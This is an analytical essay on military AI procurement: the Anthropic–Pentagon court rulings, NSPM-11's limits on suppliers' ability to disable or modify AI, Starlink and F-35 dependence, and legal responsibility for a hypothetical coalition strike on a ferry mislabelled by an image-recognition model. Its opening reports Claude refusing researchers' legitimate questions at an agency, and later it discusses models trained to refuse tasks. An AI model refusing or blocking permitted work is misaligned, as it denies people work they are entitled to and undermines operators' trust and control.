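The two rulings conflict less about the technology than they first appear to. Lin addressed the fear that Anthropic could interfere remotely, and the evidence showed that it had no means of doing so. The D.C. Circuit was concerned with behaviour built in before delivery, which needs no remote access. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. In Lin's account of what appears to be the same incident, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The incident is weak evidence about Claude Gov, but it shows that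 a model can block legitimate work without anyone at the company intending it.

The judges also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin saw punishment for criticism, while the D.C. Circuit saw a dispute over contract terms. The Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic despite the company's years of public advocacy, which supports the appeals court's view. But Hegseth also forbade contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, which a contract dispute did not require, and this supports Lin's view.

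In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked. National Law Review suggests the reading could even apply to a company that can cut off service for non-payment or send software updates. Most modern software suppliers can do at least one of these.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had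 reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court changes the result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

### What other AI companies accepted

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* says that by May the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on classified networks, but it does not give the terms. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* lists Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the companies that signed classified deals.

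More is known about OpenAI's deal, which was announced within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, because OpenAI published part of the contract. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, so a later change in policy would not loosen the limit.

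OpenAI accepted a looser limit than Anthropic wanted, one that restricts only what existing rules already restrict. But OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud and run its own safety software around them. Amodei dismissed this software as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. If the software works as OpenAI described, though, OpenAI could have more technical influence during an operation than Anthropic, which had stricter terms but no way to enforce them.

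### What NSPM-11 demands of suppliers

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the military and intelligence agencies. Besides ordering a revision of Directive 3000.09, it requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to do any of these things to an AI system that American personnel depend on for their missions:

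- prevent its use
- disable or degrade it
- materially modify it without the federal government's knowledge and approval.

The wording leaves it unclear whether government approval would excuse disabling, degrading and modifying a system, or only modifying it. The White House summary applies prior approval to all three. That reading is more practical, because an agency may want a supplier to shut down a faulty system.

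The word "capability" makes the rule strict, because a company that could switch off its service has that capability even if it has promised never to do so. Read literally, the rule covers any model that runs only on its maker's servers, unless the government can keep it running without the maker.

However, the rule may not cover the limits that started the dispute. Anthropic's two restrictions were only contract terms, and Lin found that the company could not enforce them technically. A company in that position has no obvious capability to prevent use, unless the threat of a lawsuit counts. But if it trained the model to refuse the same tasks, the rule would probably apply. The memorandum also requires agencies to adapt AI from many suppliers, so that they depend less on any one supplier.

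As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. The memorandum does not specify how many incidents make a pattern. An agency can grant an exception for up to a year where national security requires it, but its head must report the exception to two White House officials within 30 days.

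An agency can end a contract for default, if the supplier broke it, or for convenience, if the government no longer wants it. A supplier in default may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement, whereas the government normally pays for work already done when it ends a contract for convenience. A supplier that insists on a limit both sides signed has not defaulted, so the government would need different terms before it could end the contract for default. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements.

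Ending the contract also takes away software that a commander may be using. After the break with Anthropic, the Pentagon gave its organisations 180 days to remove Claude. A unit in combat might need longer, which is presumably why the memorandum allows exceptions.

### What a contract can enforce

Most contract clauses work by making a breach expensive, which will deter most companies. But they do not help a commander whose software has just stopped, because a court might take months to award damages. To protect an operation, the contract has to change what each side is physically able to do.

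The government could, for example, require suppliers to install the software on military computers, where it would run without contacting the company. Machines could be set to accept an update only if both the company and the government had signed it cryptographically, much as a Thor missile launch needed two keys. The company could deposit its code with a third party, which would release it to the government if the company stopped supporting the product, though the government would still need engineers who understood it.

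Built-in behaviour is harder to control by contract, because a buyer cannot find every refusal by reading a model's code. A clause can require the supplier to disclose known restrictions and help with testing. The Pentagon already has similar contract templates, which it issued in October 2026 to enforce the administration's rules on political neutrality in AI, according to The Vanguard USA. The rules may require a vendor that adapts another company's model to disclose the filters, instructions and extra training it has added. They do not apply to national security systems, though agencies are encouraged to follow them there where practicable.

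A ban on unapproved changes could also delay a safety repair. Suppose the image-recognition company finds that its model mistakes lifeboats for minelayers. The Next Web notes that under the memorandum a company cannot withdraw a deployed model on its own, even for safety reasons. The contract should therefore require the company to warn the commander immediately, and it should let the commander suspend the model while officials review the repair.

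A contract cannot easily force a company to sell the next version of its model. The government can buy the right to keep using the current version, but unless someone retrains it, that version will become less useful as the enemy's equipment changes.

### The case for government control

When a company and a commander disagree about a lawful operation, there is a good democratic argument that the commander's superiors should decide. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of a software company. This argument was the core of Hegseth's position, though he expressed it with a lot of abuse.

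Commanders also need to know what their equipment will do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticised Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer was writing for the America First Policy Institute, which Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, describes as aligned with Trump, but the concern does not depend on politics. Calling a company for permission during an attack would be as impractical as waiting a day for an answer from an allied capital.

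CSIS argues that the US military should own the software that orchestrates its drones, and compares leaving it with a private company to leaving the nuclear arsenal with one. Public ownership would protect the system from a chief executive's decisions and from damage to a company's reputation. It would also help if an allied government refused to use a particular vendor. Private firms would still build the software, but the military would define the problem and control the result.

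This proposal suits orchestration software because the military can specify what the software should do and let several firms compete to connect their machines. It suits the most advanced AI models less well. Former National Security Agency official Vinh Nguyen says in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz) that the United States is a large customer for a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". Buying a copy of such a model would protect the government from a sudden cut-off but would not give it the people and computing power to build the next one.

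Supporters of supplier limits can reply that government control determines who makes a decision but does not ensure that the decision is good. Even if the Pentagon owned all of a model's code, it could still use the model for a task the model performs badly.

### The case for supplier limits

The company that trained a model often knows more than the customer about how it fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposed limits came from this knowledge and that he was not second-guessing its military expertise. An aircraft manufacturer can specify a maximum safe load without taking command decisions away from the air force, and a limit on an unreliable use of AI can work the same way.

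This argument is strongest for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic's stated reason was reliability. It is weaker for surveillance, where the company mainly objected to what the technology would allow a government to do. A supplier's refusal might prevent a surveillance abuse, but the company has to defend it as a moral choice as well as an engineering judgement.

Companies should also be free to decide what they sell. Anthropic argues that the September ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). If so, some good firms may avoid defence work. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks in his paper with Nguyen how the country benefits from losing a leading AI company's technology. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported Anthropic's request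 for a rehearing (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

The Pentagon can reply that it is able to test reliability itself. It tested each new Claude model before using it, and if its results are better than the supplier's, it has no reason to defer to the supplier. It can also buy from a company that sets fewer conditions. Both are reasonable grounds for choosing another supplier, which Anthropic accepted and offered to help with, but they do not justify forbidding contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

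The two sides' practical needs are closer than their dispute suggests. A company can state its limits before the sale and explain the tests behind them, and the government can accept them or buy elsewhere. Once a commander has planned an operation around the software, the company should not be able to add limits. This leaves open who decides what counts as lawful use. Nguyen would have Congress set the boundaries, which would be more stable than leaving them to a company or the executive branch.

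### Starlink in Ukraine

The dispute with Anthropic was between a company and its own government, but in Ukraine an American company's decisions affected a foreign force at war. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, activated its Starlink satellite internet service there two days after Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022. Ukrainian units came to depend on it to communicate and operate drones.

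Elon Musk said that Starlink coverage near Crimea had never been active and that he had refused an emergency request to turn it on. He was responding to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of him, which said he had ordered engineers to switch off coverage there while Ukrainian drone boats were approaching the Russian fleet. Isaacson then corrected this widely known account and said the Ukrainians had mistakenly believed that coverage reached Crimea.

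The correction means that SpaceX declined to extend a service, rather than withdrawing one during an attack. The boats still had no link, but an accurate coverage map would have shown Ukrainian planners this beforehand.

In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the order, that Musk had told staff to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in autumn 2022. At least a hundred terminals reportedly lost service, and a Ukrainian official said that an attempt to surround Russian troops had stalled. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate.

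SpaceX has openly acknowledged a narrower limit. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to restrict Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones, because it had never meant the service to be a weapon. That June the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine. This gave the service a more dependable customer, but Ukrainian troops were relying on a contract held by the United States.

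### The F-35 and the "kill switch"

A supplying state can have similar power over an ally's equipment. About twenty countries fly or have ordered the F-35, an American stealth fighter built by Lockheed Martin. Most of them depend on the United States in several documented ways:

- Lockheed Martin writes the aircraft's main software. When a new version was late, the Pentagon stopped accepting new jets for about a year, from July 2023.
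- Mission data files help the aircraft recognise enemy radars and other threats. Laboratories at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida prepare these files for many of the allies, and Australia, Britain and Canada have shared a laboratory there.
- An American-run computer network helps users manage maintenance, and most users draw spare parts from a common pool that the Pentagon manages.

The U.S. Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2023 that the Pentagon lacked some of the technical data it needed to take over more aircraft maintenance from contractors. A government can buy thousands of aircraft without getting the right or the knowledge to repair them.

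In March 2025, after the United States suspended military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, many Europeans worried that the F-35 might contain a "kill switch" that would let the United States disable it remotely. The Pentagon's F-35 office said it had none, and Belgium's defence chief said he had seen no sign of one. Both statements come from within the programme or from one of its customers, and outsiders cannot inspect the code. However, nobody has produced public evidence of a switch.

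Allies that fly the F-35 have a serious, documented dependence on American support. An F-35 cut off from that support could probably fly the next day, but its data on enemy radars would go out of date, and it would eventually need parts that its owner could not get. An ally would have some time to respond, perhaps by using its own stocks or flying less. Israel has reduced the problem by negotiating unusual freedom to add its own systems and maintain its own aircraft.

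### What NSPM-11 offers an ally

The memorandum's protection covers AI systems that "our men and women" depend on, meaning American personnel. In the invented task force, it would apply to drone A's image-recognition model and to the orchestration software, which the US government licenses. It would not clearly apply to the copies of the model in munition B and boat C, which Britain and Australia license separately. A lawyer might argue that the American commander depends on those machines too, but the White House states that the memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

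Britain and Australia would still benefit indirectly. If the orchestration company could not switch off the software for the American commander, the allies connected to it would probably keep their service too. But the memorandum protects only against companies acting without federal approval. It would not prevent the federal government from cutting off another country's access itself. During the suspension in March 2025, the American company Maxar confirmed that the government had cut off Ukraine's access to satellite images through a US programme.

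An approval system run by one country could also leave the invented task force with mismatched software if the United States and Britain approved updates at different speeds. The United States might approve a change to the orchestration software that Britain thought unsafe. The allies could seek a right to be consulted before such updates, but only from the American government or through their own contracts.

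An ally that wants real protection has to negotiate it for itself. Britain's licence for the model in munition B could let Britain keep using the current version, require a copy of the code to be stored in Britain, and ban updates without British approval. Britain should then disconnect the munition from every American network during an exercise and see what still works. If the munition cannot find a target without a server in the United States, Britain will still have time to buy something else.

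## Who is responsible when a shared system causes unlawful harm?

Suppose the invented task force attacks a passenger ferry by mistake. At dusk, boat C films the ferry, and the image-recognition model on board labels it a minelayer. The orchestration software receives the label and assigns munition B to attack. An hour earlier, the American commander approved attacks on any minelayer in that part of the strait, so the software does not request approval again. A British operator, who sees only a position and the word "minelayer", launches the munition, which finds a vessel at that position and dives into it, killing 20 passengers. The image-recognition company had released a fix for this error a week earlier, but Australia was still reviewing it.

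Killing civilians does not by itself make the strike unlawful. International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, forbids attacks directed at civilians and requires those who decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. An honest mistake after proper checks may break no rule. In the invented case, nobody looked at the picture, although munition B could have circled while someone checked it. A court could well find that the task force neglected a feasible precaution, which would make the strike unlawful even though nobody meant to hit a ferry.

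### Which states have to answer for it

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. International courts treat many of them as binding custom, although they are not a treaty. Under the articles, a state is responsible for what its own armed forces do. A British operator launched munition B, so Britain is the obvious state to hold responsible.

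Article 6 does not shift Britain's responsibility to the United States. When one state places a unit at another's disposal, the receiving state is responsible for the unit's conduct if the unit is exercising that state's governmental authority. According to the Commission's commentary, the unit must also be under the receiving state's exclusive direction and control. The American commander's tactical control of munition B falls far short of that, because Britain keeps full command and a British officer keeps operational control.

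The United States is still responsible for what its commander did, because the approval was American conduct and American forces have their own duty to take feasible precautions. The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out these duties in most detail, but it accepts the basic duty.

Australia supplied the false report. Under article 16, a state that assists another's wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would be wrongful for it too. Australia believed the vessel was a minelayer, so it lacked that knowledge. The case against Australia would be stronger if its officers had known that their version confused ferries with minelayers and had kept sending its reports for targeting. Even then, lawyers disagree about whether the assisting state must also intend to help the wrongful act. A claimant might do better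 to argue that Australia neglected its own duty to take precautions.

Article 47 covers cases where several states are responsible for the same act. The injured state can pursue any of them but cannot recover more than its total loss. If the ferry's home state lost $30 million, it could claim the whole sum from Britain, which could then try to recover a share from the United States. The article does not fix the size of that share. NATO's 1951 Status of Forces Agreement has a formula for damage that visiting forces cause in a host country. If several states are responsible, or nobody can tell which one is, they generally split the cost equally. Its drafters had incidents such as road accidents in mind, but the task force's governments could adopt a similar rule for machines before they know whose machine will fail.

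### How courts divided conduct in Kosovo, Iraq and Srebrenica

Often one state has formal authority while another has actual control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that paying, training and equipping the Contra rebels in Nicaragua did not make the United States responsible for their crimes. For that, the United States would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which the rebels committed them. In 2011 the International Law Commission adopted a similar test for troops that a state lends to an international organisation.

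Courts have not applied this idea consistently. In *Behrami* (2007), a father sued France in the European Court of Human Rights after an unexploded NATO cluster bomblet killed one of his sons and badly injured another in a part of Kosovo where French troops had been in charge. The court dismissed his case, together with one about detention by the NATO-led force. It held that the UN mission was responsible for clearing the bomblets and that the Security Council had "ultimate authority and control" over the NATO-led force. It therefore attributed both the failure to clear the bomblets and the detention to the UN, which it had no power to judge. Many lawyers criticised the ruling because the Council took no part in the force's daily decisions.

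The same court moved towards a test of actual control in *Al-Jedda* (2011). British troops in Iraq had held Hilal Al-Jedda for more than three years without charge, and Britain argued that the troops belonged to a UN-authorised force. The court held Britain responsible because the UN Security Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority over the troops' actions.

*Nuhanović* (2013) is the most useful of the three for a coalition. In July 1995, Dutch peacekeepers under UN command at Srebrenica made the father and brother of Hasan Nuhanović, a UN interpreter, leave their compound. Bosnian Serb forces then killed both men. The Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands responsible because its government had been closely involved in the evacuation, and added that a state and the UN can both be responsible for the same conduct. A lower court had also considered who had the power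 to prevent what happened. In a related case in 2019, the Supreme Court made the Netherlands pay 10 per cent of the damages for about 350 other victims, because it judged that they would have had a 10 per cent chance of surviving if the troops had let them choose to stay.

In the invented case, many people could have prevented the strike. The American commander could have required someone to look at the image, the British officer could have refused the launch, and Australia could have stopped sending the old model's labels for targeting. A court that followed *Nuhanović* could hold more than one state responsible. But the families might struggle to find such a court. The European Court of Human Rights can hear claims against Britain but not against the United States or Australia, and lawyers still dispute when its convention covers people a state attacks abroad.

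### When is a commander criminally responsible?

A commander who orders a war crime is responsible for the order. A separate rule, command responsibility, covers commanders who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Its main sources are articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I and article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

| Element | What a prosecutor must show | In the invented case |
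|---|---|---|
| Effective control | The commander was in fact able to prevent or punish the crime | The commander could withhold tasks or stop a strike, but only Britain could punish its operator |
| Knowledge | Protocol: the commander knew, or had information that should have led to that conclusion. Statute: a military commander knew or should have known | Nobody had reason to suspect that the operator planned a crime |
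| Failure to act | The commander did not take the available measures to prevent or punish; the Statute also covers failure to report the crime to the proper authorities | After a suspected crime, the commander would have to report it to Britain |

"Effective control" here means a superior's practical power over people who commit crimes, which differs from its meaning in state responsibility. Coalition command can weaken that power. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeals judges acquitted the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulties of commanding troops in another country from a distance.

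The larger obstacle is that command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. A munition cannot commit a crime, and an operator who believes the target is a minelayer has not intentionally attacked civilians, so a prosecutor would have to examine the commander's own decision. Approving attacks at dusk without any check of the images might be reckless if the commander had read a test report showing that the model mislabels one ferry in 20 at dusk. The Yugoslavia tribunal interpreted "wilful" attacks on civilians, a grave breach of Additional Protocol I, to include reckless ones. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, so the International Criminal Court might acquit on the same facts. Britain and Australia have joined both treaties. The United States has joined neither, but the court could still try an American for a crime in a member state's waters.

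A 2009 airstrike shows how hard such prosecutions are. Georg Klein, a German colonel, ordered American jets to bomb two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz, Afghanistan, after an informant said only insurgents were there. The bombs killed dozens of people, including many civilians. German prosecutors closed the case because Klein had believed the informant, and in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found their investigation adequate. The American commander in the hypothetical task force relied on a model instead of an informant, but could make the same defence.

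An approval can also go out of date. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks. The formation scatters before the swarm arrives, and the drones search for individual tanks. If the attack breaks the law, it is unclear whether the officer who approved the original target is responsible. A commander could reduce this uncertainty by giving each approval an area, an expiry time and a list of changes in the situation that would cancel it.

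### What about the operators?

The British operator has a duty to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. That duty has little effect if the screen shows only a position and a label. An operator who had seen the ferry's passengers and launched anyway could face a murder or war-crimes charge, but one who followed procedure and trusted the label probably could not.

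Military discipline may apply when personnel break the law of armed conflict without committing a war crime. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, killing 42 people. The American investigation concluded that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict but had not committed a war crime, because they did not know they were attacking a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people and prosecuted nobody.

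False labels are dangerous even without a mixed fleet. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school they had labelled as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the human operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for lawful use of an AI tool. That rule is right for assigning duties, but it would be unfair to punish an operator for an error that only someone else could see.

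### Can the families sue the companies?

In the United States, a contractor can often avoid liability for defects in military equipment. The main case is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine co-pilot, drowned when his helicopter crashed into the sea. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if:

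- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them; and
- the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The majority reasoned that the government must be free to trade some safety for military performance, and that contractors would otherwise pass the cost of lawsuits on to it. Justice William Brennan objected that the Court was creating a protection that Congress had declined to enact.

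The specifications condition is hard to apply to a trained model. An engineer can specify which way a hatch opens, but not each of the millions of numbers inside an image-recognition model. The government might instead approve a performance target, such as correctly identifying 95 per cent of minelayers. The company could argue that this target was precise enough. A victim could reply that officials never considered, let alone approved, the feature that made the model mistake ferries for minelayers. Which argument is stronger probably depends on whether the government tested the model on ferries and accepted the results.

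Updates affect the other two conditions. In the invented case, the company released a repair, and if it explained the danger clearly, it has a good argument that it gave the warning. Its defence would be much weaker if it had known about the error and described the repair as a routine improvement. NSPM-11 requires federal approval for changes to AI systems, which could help suppliers by leaving a record that the government accepted each new version.

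Foreign victims face another barrier. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, victims' relatives sued the United States and companies that built the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims in 1992, holding that people harmed in combat could not bring them. *Boyle* would not bind a British or Australian court, but the families would still need a court with jurisdiction over the company. The governments could spare families much of this by agreeing to compensate them first and recover money from the suppliers later, under their contracts.

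### Does autonomy leave a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that sufficiently autonomous weapons may kill people without anyone being responsible. In his view, the programmers are not to blame if they warned users that the machine might attack the wrong target. The commander cannot fairly be blamed for a choice they could neither predict nor control, and punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought that fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

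Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the commander accepts the risk by choosing to use one. Armies already hold officers responsible for firing artillery that may miss. Sparrow had already answered that an artillery shell does not choose its target. His distinction matters less when testers have measured the error rate. A commander who knows that the model will mistake one ferry in 20 for a minelayer is responsible for taking that risk, regardless of how the model makes the mistake. The defenders' argument is weaker if the model fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed.

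Michael Robillard argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018) that the machine makes no real choice and that its behaviour comes from the people who designed it. This is plausible for today's software, but tracing a death to people does not show that any of them did wrong. Hundreds of engineers may have worked carefully on the model that misidentified the ferry.

Marcus Schulzke (2013) would distribute responsibility along the chain of command and among developers. His approach fits the invented case well because several people made identifiable choices to allow attacks without checking images, to launch on a label alone, and to keep using the old model. But each share of responsibility could become so small that nobody receives a serious penalty. Shared command increases this risk because the people involved answer to three governments. A rule naming one officer who must be satisfied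 with the identification would help, provided that officer has the image and enough time to examine it.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) accept that nobody will be to blame for some deaths. They argue that people tolerate this with bridges and medicines that meet a proper safety standard, and that weapons could have a standard too. If an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians than the alternative, forbidding it because no one could be blamed would lead to more civilian deaths. People who value blame mainly because it prevents future deaths should probably accept this argument if the safety evidence is good, but those who think victims are owed a person to answer for their deaths will not accept it.

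Legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) proposes "war torts", under which a state would pay for serious violations by its autonomous weapons even if no individual was at fault. This would compensate the ferry passengers' families and give states a reason to buy safer weapons, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks a person should be held responsible for the deaths. Sparrow's responsibility gap exists in criminal law because a conviction usually requires a guilty mind, but it is much smaller for states, which can break the law through carelessness.

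### Reviewing a weapon whose model keeps changing

A state can try to prevent unlawful strikes by reviewing a weapon before fielding it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Britain and Australia are bound by it, and the United States conducts similar reviews as a matter of policy. Each state has to reach its own conclusion, so Britain could use Australian test results for the shared model but could not simply adopt Australia's approval, because the two weapons attack differently and the states may have different treaty obligations.

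The article does not define when an update makes a weapon new. A sensible test is whether the update changes what the weapon may attack, where it can operate safely or how often it makes mistakes. By that test, adding a class of target would require a legal review, but a new map display would not. Retraining a model in flight, as in the 2023 AUKUS trial, would leave no time for a review.

Reviewers could instead approve limits in advance. They might allow a retrained model into use only if it added no new targets and misidentified fewer than one civilian vessel in 1,000 on a fixed set of test images. If it failed, the machine would keep the old version. Governments also need a fast way to approve safety repairs. In the invented case, Australia's caution about new software left a more dangerous version in service. Someone should at least have stopped using that version's labels for attacks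 in the meantime.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American autonomous weapons also need a policy review. The January 2023 edition of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve every strike. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) points out that the directive does not forbid developing or deploying weapons that select and engage targets with no further intervention. This contradicts the claim by the Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS that the directive had always kept a human operator in the loop.

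The directive requires weapons to work under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or ask the operator for input. Operators must be able to understand the system's controls and status, and relevant personnel must be able to audit the system's technology and data sources.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three at both stages. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. A modified weapon has to go through both stages again if changes to its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures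 put it outside the earlier approval.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons, and supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against attacking equipment. The 2012 edition also let the deputy secretary of defense waive most requirements, but not the legal review, when there was an urgent military need.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the process works. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to tell campaigners whether any had. The lack of known reviews could mean that the process deterred risky projects, that the exemptions covered most of them, or that the results were secret.

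The directive would normally require senior approval for drone A in the invented task force. Its main policy section covers weapons the United States sells or transfers abroad, but has no procedure for an ally's weapon under American tactical control. The American commander would still have to use munition B with appropriate care and within the law of war.

### The overdue revision and the software above the weapons

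The update that President Trump ordered in NSPM-11 was due by 3 September 2026, with yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon appears not to have published it by early December, so the 2023 edition seems to remain in force. Yearly reviews make sense because the technology changes much too fast for another gap of more than ten years, like the one between the first two editions.

The directive currently excludes systems that are not weapon systems. A company could argue that its orchestration software is exempt because it only passes tasks to weapons, even if the software chose the ferry as a target and sent munition B to attack it. CSIS proposes a wider definition of an autonomous weapon system that would bring such software under the directive. In support, it cites NSPM-11, which treats AI as a series of layers, places accountability at every level of command and requires AI systems to be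 controllable.

The proposal would have been useful in the invented case. Reviewers of the orchestration software might have asked why it treated one boat's label as enough for an attack, and why the commander's approval lasted an hour without a fresh check. Reviewing the whole program would be expensive, though, because the same software may also route supply drones and update maps. The Pentagon could limit the senior review to functions that select targets or assign armed machines to strikes. Developers would then have to keep those functions separate enough to be tested independently.

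### What the Senate committee would add

The Senate Armed Services Committee included rules for autonomous weapons and military AI in its defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association, commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Weapons would need human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, and fail-safe manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic they used to select targets.

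The bill would write the directive's review process into law, set testing criteria and create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Records of near misses would be especially useful to a coalition, because if the model mislabels a ferry without consequences, the same error could cause harm later. The Pentagon's testing office would oversee much of the work, yet the administration had asked to cut the office's budget by two thirds. The bill would also ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from nuclear targeting.

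The bill still defines human judgement loosely. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing into law that humans have the central role in decisions about force. That would make it harder for a later defence secretary to remove that role. But the two chambers had not agreed on a final defence act by early December, so none of these rules was yet law.

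### Two more years of talks in Geneva

International negotiators have made slower progress. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In 2019 they endorsed the principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines.

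UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the treaty's review conference that November, but not on its legal nature. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations. Midway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of binding rules.

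The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker result. Members told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, and recalled that 163 states had voted in a UN committee the month before to support negotiating an instrument.

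The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one country can block a text. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists also blamed both countries. A treaty outside the convention could avoid the veto, but it would not bind countries that stayed out.

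Existing humanitarian law applies to the hypothetical ferry strike. New rules could make a breach easier to prove, for example by requiring a person to confirm certain targets. The three governments would probably still have to agree on who pays.

### The records an investigator would need

Every question about the invented ferry strike depends on facts that different owners hold.

| Record of the invented strike | Who has it | What it can establish |
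|---|---|---|
| Boat C's original recording | Australia | Whether a person would have recognised a ferry |
| The model's label, its confidence and its software version | Australia | What the machine reported, and how certain it was |
| Test results, known faults and repair notices | The image-recognition company and the three governments | Who knew about the error, and when |
| The task, the rule that produced it and the alternatives | The orchestration company and the American headquarters | Why the software chose an attack, and why it chose munition B |
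| The approval, and what was on the commander's screen | The American headquarters | What the commander allowed and could have checked |
| The launch order, British limits and munition B's last images | Britain | Whether anyone could still have stopped the strike |

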